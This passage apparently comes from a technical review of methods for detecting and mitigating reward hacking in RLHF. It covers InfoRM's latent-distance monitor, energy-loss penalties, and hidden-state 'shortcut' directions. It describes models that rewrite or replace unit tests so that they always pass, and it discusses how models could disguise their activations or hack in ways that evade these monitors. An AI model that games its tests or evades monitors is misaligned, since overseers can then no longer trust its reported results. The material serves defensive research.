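| Edits that change only length, formatting or agreement with the user | Known shortcuts |
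| Repeated prompts, missing punctuation and gibberish inserted into good answers | Crude faults that benchmarks rarely cover |
| Comparison of best-of-n choices with scores from a differently built reward model | Errors peculiar to one reward model that appear under moderate optimisation |
| Adversarial search, with people judging the results | Faults nobody thought to test for, unless the second reward model shares them |
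| A short trial run, with people judging the policy's responses | A poor match between reward model and policy, and errors that all the reward models share |

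## Detecting reward hacking while the policy trains

Checks before training cover only responses that people or a search procedure have already produced. The policy writes new ones as it trains, so developers also have to detect exploitation during the run. The proxy reward rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting an error, so it can't be used to tell the two apart. Human judgements of the policy's latest outputs would show which is happening, but collecting them throughout a run is slow and expensive.

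Researchers have looked for warning signs of reward hacking in hidden states, which training computes anyway. The reward model's hidden states can show that a response differs from those the policy wrote at the start of training. The policy's hidden states can show how its internal processing changes during training, and sometimes that it is about to write a response that exploits the reward model's errors.

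### A reward model with a bottleneck

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model called InfoRM. Its encoder turns each response into a normal distribution over a latent vector s, with a mean and a standard deviation for each of its 128 or 256 coordinates. The model samples s from that distribution, and a small decoder network computes the reward from s alone.

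Training maximises

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

where X is the pair of responses, S their latent vectors and Y the annotator's choice. The mutual information I measures, in nats, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is large when the latent vectors predict the choice. The second is large when they record details of the responses beyond what the choice itself reveals, and β sets the price of those details.

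Neither term is easy to compute, so InfoRM trains on a bound, which gives each pair the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + β · (KL_chosen + KL_rejected)

The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss. Each KL term measures how far a response's latent distribution is from a standard normal. A coordinate with mean m and standard deviation t contributes ½(m² + t² − 1 − ln t²). If m = 0 and t = 1 for every response, the coordinate carries no information about the response and contributes zero. With m = 2 and t = 0.5, it contributes 2.3 nats.

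Suppose exactly one response in each pair ends with an offer of further help, and annotators choose this response in a share p of pairs. Each nat the latent vectors record about the offer incurs a penalty of at least β, and at most a fraction (2p − 1)² of it helps to predict the choice. If nothing else distinguishes the responses, the bottleneck should discard the offer unless (2p − 1)² is greater than β. With β = 0.1, the value that worked best for Miao and colleagues, p has to exceed about 66% for the offer to be worth encoding.

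The bottleneck would therefore remove a 60% preference for the closing line but keep a 70% one. It removes information that does little to predict annotators' choices, whether or not that information relates to quality.

InfoRM generalised somewhat better than a standard reward model. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 1.2 to 3.8 points higher across four backbones, while its accuracy on unseen pairs from the training source was mostly about the same. Policies trained against it also wrote shorter responses.

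### Measuring distance from the starting policy

The starting policy's responses form a cluster in InfoRM's latent space. Because the reward depends only on the latent vector, a policy can raise the reward only by changing that vector. If the policy relies on one exaggerated pattern, the vector should eventually move to a region where ordinary responses rarely fall. An ordinary reward model's hidden states also encode many details that hardly affect preferences, so a response can be unusual there for harmless reasons.

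Miao and colleagues measure how unusual a latent vector is by its Mahalanobis distance from the cluster,

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

where μ is the average latent vector of the starting policy's responses and Σ is their covariance matrix. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing each squared deviation by that coordinate's variance before adding them up.

Suppose a cluster of ordinary responses is centred on (0, 0), with variance 4 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second. The point (4, 0) is 4 units from the centre and (2, 2) is 2.8 units away, but their Mahalanobis distances are √(16/4) = 2.0 and √(4/4 + 4/0.25) = 4.1. The point (2, 2) is more anomalous because ordinary responses often vary by several units in the first coordinate but almost never by 2 units in the second.

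If the cluster is normally distributed, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each response a p-value, the probability that a response from the starting policy would lie at least as far out. In the example, the p-value is 0.14 for (4, 0) and 0.0002 for (2, 2). The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses with a p-value below 0.01.

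The number of coordinates matters. With two, a response counts as an outlier at a distance of 3.0. With 128, ordinary responses already lie about 11.3 from the centre and the cut-off is 13.0, so an otherwise typical response has to move more than 6 standard deviations in a single direction before it counts. Smaller shifts in many directions at once add up to the same effect. (The researchers first apply a further mapping that preserves local differences between latent vectors, so the number of dimensions in their test may be lower.)

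In theory, about 1% of the starting policy's responses should count as outliers. The actual share will probably be higher, because the method discards the most distant of these responses before estimating the covariance, to bring the rest closer to a normal distribution. A developer should therefore compute the MOP on a fresh sample from the starting policy and watch for a rise above that baseline during training.

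### What the InfoRM tests found

Miao and colleagues trained policies from Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained the reward models on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, then had the policies answer prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled some of the responses as hacked. In plots for all four models, these responses lay well outside the starting cluster, while the trained policies' other responses stayed inside it. When a policy was trained against a standard reward model, the MOP started low and then rose sharply.

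In a comparison on Llama 2, Euclidean and cosine distances didn't separate the hacked responses from the others. Outliers in the standard reward model's hidden states weren't a reliable sign of hacking. Distance can still be useful in ordinary reward models, since discarding distant responses improved a policy in the MRMBench experiments, but the MOP needs an InfoRM model.

InfoRM can also serve only as a monitor, while the policy trains against a different reward model. Miao and colleagues trained Llama 2 against a standard reward model and stopped when the MOP indicated reward hacking. On two sets of prompts, the resulting policy had a higher win rate than one trained with a KL penalty. This is the most practical result in the paper, because the monitor stays independent of the reward that the policy is trained to raise.

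### How GPT-4 decided what counts as hacked

The experiments had no gold reward. GPT-4 checked each response against its prompt for severe repetition, refusal of a harmless request out of excessive caution, and straying far from the question. A response with any of these faults counted as hacked.

These labels don't depend on the reward. A repetitive response with a low score counts as hacked even though it exploits nothing, while a fluent falsehood with a high score is not counted. The plots therefore show that InfoRM's latent space separates three conspicuous faults from ordinary text, but not that it would reveal a confident error or subtle flattery.

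A related paper by the same research group, on the policy's hidden states, reports that people agreed with GPT-4's hacking labels more than 95% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common hacking was. If only 5% of responses showed hacking, a judge that always answered "no" would also agree with people 95% of the time.

A hacked response can also lie inside the cluster. The bottleneck discards details that didn't help to predict annotators' choices, so two responses that differ only in such details get the same latent distribution. If annotators rarely checked references, InfoRM may encode a fabricated citation and a genuine one identically, and no measure of distance in the latent space could then distinguish them.

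### When an outlier is a real improvement

A policy that learns to write better answers will also move away from its starting cluster. If the decoder is linear, a response that scores k standard deviations above the starting policy's average must have a Mahalanobis distance of at least k from the cluster's mean.

Suppose the reward in the two-coordinate example is the first coordinate, whose standard deviation is 2. The point (4, 0) scores 2 standard deviations above average at a distance of 2.0, the smallest distance possible for that score. The point (2, 2) scores only 1 standard deviation above average at a distance of 4.1, because most of its distance comes from the second coordinate, which doesn't affect the reward. A developer could inspect outliers in order, starting with those much further out than their scores require. But a hack that exaggerates exactly what the reward measures,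 such as length, would look as efficient as a real improvement.

In the experiments, responses that were real improvements mostly stayed inside the cluster. GPT-4 preferred the trained policies' responses to the starting policies' responses, but the trained policies' responses without any of the three faults still overlapped with the starting policies' responses. The policies had 7 or 8 billion parameters and made moderate gains in general conversation. A policy that learned something new, such as checking its own proofs, could produce many outliers that deserve their scores.

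For this reason, the MOP is better for deciding when to inspect responses than for judging them. If it jumps from 2% to 20%, a person should be able to tell from a few dozen of the new outliers whether the responses have become repetitive or just better.

### Penalising the distance

Miao and colleagues also use the distance D as a penalty in the training objective. Their information-bottleneck latent (IBL) regulariser replaces the reward r with r − γD. With γ = 0.1, the reward falls by 0.2 at the point (4, 0) and by 0.41 at (2, 2).

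GPT-4 compared responses from policies trained in different ways. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the first method in each row, averaged over the four language models.

| Comparison | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM against standard reward model | +47 | +60 |
| InfoRM against standard reward model with KL penalty | +54 | 0 |
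| InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM alone | +6 | +21 |
| InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM with KL penalty | +40 | +6 |

The standard reward model without a KL penalty did worst, but few developers would leave the penalty out. With it, the standard model matched InfoRM on harmlessness prompts and slightly beat it with Qwen and Llama 3. Adding IBL put InfoRM ahead on all four models. On helpfulness prompts, the KL penalty lowered quality a lot and IBL didn't. This fits the researchers' explanation that KL restricts the wording of responses, whereas IBL allows any wording whose latent vector is ordinary.

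IBL penalises every response that isn't exactly at the cluster's centre. In 128 dimensions, a typical response from the starting policy loses about 1.1 points at γ = 0.1. The penalty could therefore make a policy's responses more alike, which win rates don't measure.

The paper's theoretical argument is a sensible motivation for the IBL penalty, but it does not establish the claimed equivalence to pessimistic reinforcement learning, which scores each response by the lowest reward consistent with the preference data. The proof assumes a linear decoder and preference pairs generated by the starting policy, whereas the experiments used a small neural network as the decoder and pairs from Anthropic's dataset. The proof also swaps the order of a minimum and an average, which generally gives a more pessimistic objective than the original.

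Once a policy trains with IBL, a low MOP is weak evidence that hacking has stopped, because IBL trains the policy to reduce the distance from which the MOP is calculated. Win rates and GPT-4's labels are better evidence, since IBL doesn't optimise them directly. A developer who wants to use the MOP to detect hacking should leave that distance out of the reward, or compute the MOP with a second InfoRM model.

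### Energy loss in the policy's last layer

The policy's hidden states may change too. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang et al., 2025) defines the "energy" of a hidden state, a name with no physical meaning, as the sum of its coordinates' absolute values. A layer's energy loss is the energy of its input minus the energy of its output, averaged over the tokens of a response. If the input for one token is (3, −2, 1) and the output is (1, −1, 0.5), the loss for that token is 6 − 2.5 = 3.5.

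Energy loss in the last layer rose throughout training in four policies trained with PPO on conversation and summarisation, mainly because the layer's output shrank. It was especially high for responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked, using the same approach as in the InfoRM tests. Patterns in earlier layers were less consistent.

Their method, EPPO, penalises the change. It records the starting policy's energy loss on each prompt and uses the reward

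r − η · |energy loss of starting policy − energy loss of current policy|

If the starting policy's energy loss on a prompt was 3.5, the current policy's is 5.5 and η is 0.5, the response loses 1 point. It would also lose 1 point if the energy loss fell to 1.5.

On Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 preferred EPPO's responses on 59% of helpfulness prompts and those of PPO with a KL penalty on 11%. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 46% and 21%. The advantage varied by model and was only 36% to 34% for Mistral on harmlessness prompts. Win rates fell late in training under plain PPO but not under EPPO. EPPO also improved policies trained against InfoRM, which suggests that the two penalties address partly different problems.

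The explanation for these results is less convincing. Miao and colleagues argue that a high energy loss limits how much a response can depend on its prompt, so that the policy falls back on stock patterns. They prove that the mutual information between prompt and response is at most

E[(ΔE + α)²] / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²)

where ΔE is the energy loss, σ is a constant, and α is the layer's average output energy minus its average input energy. But α is then just minus the average energy loss. If both averages cover the same responses, the expectation in the formula is the variance of the energy loss. Raising the energy loss by 2 on every prompt leaves the bound unchanged, so the theorem doesn't explain why a rising average should be harmful.

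The paper's measurements support the idea better. The researchers compared how predictable each response was with and without its prompt, and found that responses with very high energy losses depended less on the prompt. Monitoring energy loss would catch a policy that drifts towards generic warnings or long farewells, but it might miss sycophancy, because sycophantic responses are tailored closely to the user's opinions.

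The experiments also don't separate the effects of hacking from those of training in general. The energy loss rose from the beginning, even while the policy was improving, so a developer can't tell from a rise alone whether the policy is hacking the reward. Training one policy on a gold reward and another on a faulty proxy, both to the same KL divergence, would show how much of the rise is specific to hacking.

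### Tracking a shortcut direction

A more specific approach is to look inside the policy for a concept related to cheating. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, did this for models that learned to rewrite the tests used to score their code. The reward came from a program rather than a learned reward model. Code earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing every test.

The two main models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 3B, trained on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. They were allowed to overwrite the test function, though the prompts never suggested doing so. The same three phases appeared in five runs of each model. For about 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but failed their own versions, which still checked the answers. For the next 15 steps or so, they mostly tried to solve the problems. After that, they mostly hacked,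 replacing the tests with print statements that could not fail.

The models' return to hacking depended on how often honest attempts earned a reward. When given easier problems, Phi kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama solved fewer and did return. Limiting the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update made both models return to hacking sooner.

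To track what happened inside the models, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each of three concepts: shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. None of the pairs concerned programming. One shortcut pair contrasts closing support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric counts closures, with fixing the problem. For each concept, they computed a direction by averaging the difference between the hidden states for the two kinds of sentence. The directions barely changed during training. Those from the original and trained models had cosines of at least 0.99.

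The shortcut score rose with the hacking rate and separated hacked from honest attempts with an AUROC of 0.97. Control directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached only 0.51 to 0.57. The deception score rose modestly, and its values for hacked and honest attempts overlapped a lot. Evaluation awareness rose moderately in Phi and hardly at all in Llama.

Wu and Tang suggest that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking rather than deliberate deception. The comparison is weak evidence for this because it depends on how well each set of sentences matches the behaviour. The shortcut sentences describe gaming a metric, which is almost exactly what a model does when it rewrites a test. The deception sentences describe hidden intentions, but the coding task didn't require a model to hide anything.

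### Using the shortcut score in training

Wu and Tang then used the score to reduce the reward of suspicious attempts. For each problem, the policy writes 16 attempts, and z is the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's shortcut score exceeds the group's average. In the more successful version, an attempt with positive z has its reward multiplied by

1 − α · σ(z)

with α = 2. (The paper describes reading the score at the prompt's last token, but that would give all 16 attempts the same score, so the measurement presumably comes from the attempt itself.)

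This penalty is harsher than it looks, because σ(z) is above 0.5 for any positive z, so any positive reward turns negative when the attempt's score is above average. At z = 1, a reward of 3.5 becomes −1.6. Even a correct solution loses its entire reward if it scores slightly above average.

The table shows how often the trained models hacked when they could edit the tests, and how many LeetCode problems they solved when they couldn't.

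| Training | Phi: hacked | Phi: solved | Llama: hacked | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Access, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction removed while generating | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty from the shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

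The shortcut penalty restored most of the lost coding ability and did somewhat better than the judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku. It also reduced hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% in the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and from 75.2% to 16.0% in the one with 8 billion. When the models had no access to the tests, the penalty lowered LeetCode performance by at most 0.2 points, which is surprisingly little for such a harsh rule. If the score is unrelated to correctness in honest attempts, the penalty discards good examples at random, which wastes data but doesn't push the policy in a wrong direction.

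Locking the test file still worked far better than any of the interventions (first row of the table). Wu and Tang note that restricting access to the tests is generally simpler than intervening on hidden states. They present the writable tests as a way to study hacking rather than a typical production setup. A learned reward has no equivalent of a locked file, so a penalty of this kind would be more valuable there.

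The penalty has a serious weakness because it compares attempts at the same problem with each other. If all 16 attempts are hacks, those with below-average shortcut scores keep their full reward, and training makes them more probable. The policy can then learn to hack in ways that don't raise the score. Remeasuring the AUROC on the hacks that remain after training would show whether this had happened.

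### Hacking and declining as opposite directions

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) warn that capable models can learn to disguise their activations when they train against a monitor. They therefore keep the monitor out of training and intervene while the finished model is running.

The data were 103 transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, working as a coding agent for up to 120 turns. Many of the tasks had deliberately faulty tests that the model could pass only by hacking, for instance by hard-coding the expected answer. The model hacked successfully in 42 transcripts. Another language model, GLM-5, labelled short segments of the transcripts as hacking, explicitly declining to hack, or neither. Its hacking labels had an F1 score of 0.784 against human labels, so they are fairly noisy.

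An obvious way to compute a hacking direction is to take the average hidden state of hacking segments and subtract the average of everything else in the same transcript. Meek and colleagues computed this and a matching direction for declining, and the two had a cosine of 0.35. Hacking and declining both tend to come at the end of a stretch of reasoning, just before the model acts, so both directions partly capture that a decision is near. If both directions are scaled to unit length, about two thirds of the hacking direction's squared length lies along their average, the component they share. Nadaf's confidence and hedging vectors had a similar shared component.

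Subtracting the declining direction from the hacking direction removes that component. A method that translates directions into words placed one end of the resulting direction close to "trick" and "disguised", and the other close to the Chinese words for "confirm" and "correct". The projection onto this direction fluctuated strongly before the model hacked. A monitor might therefore work better using the highest value in a stretch of text rather than the average, because averaging would dilute a brief spike.

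To reduce hacking, the researchers cap the projection p at a threshold τ:

h ← h − max(0, p − τ) · u

where u is the direction scaled to unit length. With τ = 3, a hidden state with a projection of 5 moves back by 2 and one with a projection of 2 stays as it is. Ordinary steering subtracts the same amount from every token, including the many that have nothing to do with hacking.

Meek and colleagues report that their interventions reduced hacking significantly without comparable losses in coherence or capability, and that directions from coding tasks also reduced hacking in natural-language tasks. They obtained the difference-in-means direction from only 24 training transcripts, five of which contained no hacking. Written instructions against reward hacking also worked well, but the researchers expect their effect to fade over very long contexts.

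During a training run, the direction itself is more useful to a developer than capping activations along it. Capping changes the model's current behaviour but doesn't correct the reward that trained the model to hack. Measuring the projection of activations onto the direction at regular intervals, without feeding it back into the reward, could show when hacking begins.

### From test suites to learned rewards

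Both studies of cheating directions use coding tasks scored by tests, so they are only indirect evidence about learned reward models. The transfer to ordinary language is encouraging, but the known hacks of reward models differ from test tampering, and the findings may not apply to them.

Overwriting a test is a distinct act, and the text a model learned from contains many descriptions of such acts as cheating. A policy exploits a reward model's bias more gradually. Suppose each extra paragraph raises the reward slightly, and the policy's answers grow from three paragraphs to eight over thousands of updates. No single response contains a trick, and the policy may just have learned to write longer answers, in which case its shortcut score could stay flat.

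The sign of hacking might then appear in a direction that was irrelevant to the coding tasks. Verbosity, one of Wu and Tang's controls, didn't distinguish hacked code from honest code, but it could be the best indicator for a policy that exploits a length bias. Developers who have already measured the reward model's biases know which directions to track, but for an unknown bias they would have to rely on less specific signs, such as the MOP or the energy loss.

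Researchers could test this by training one policy against a reward model with a deliberate length bias and another against a corrected version, then tracking the shortcut and verbosity directions in both policies. If the shortcut score rose only under the biased reward, the coding results would carry over to learned rewards. If only verbosity rose, a shortcut monitor would miss this kind of hacking.
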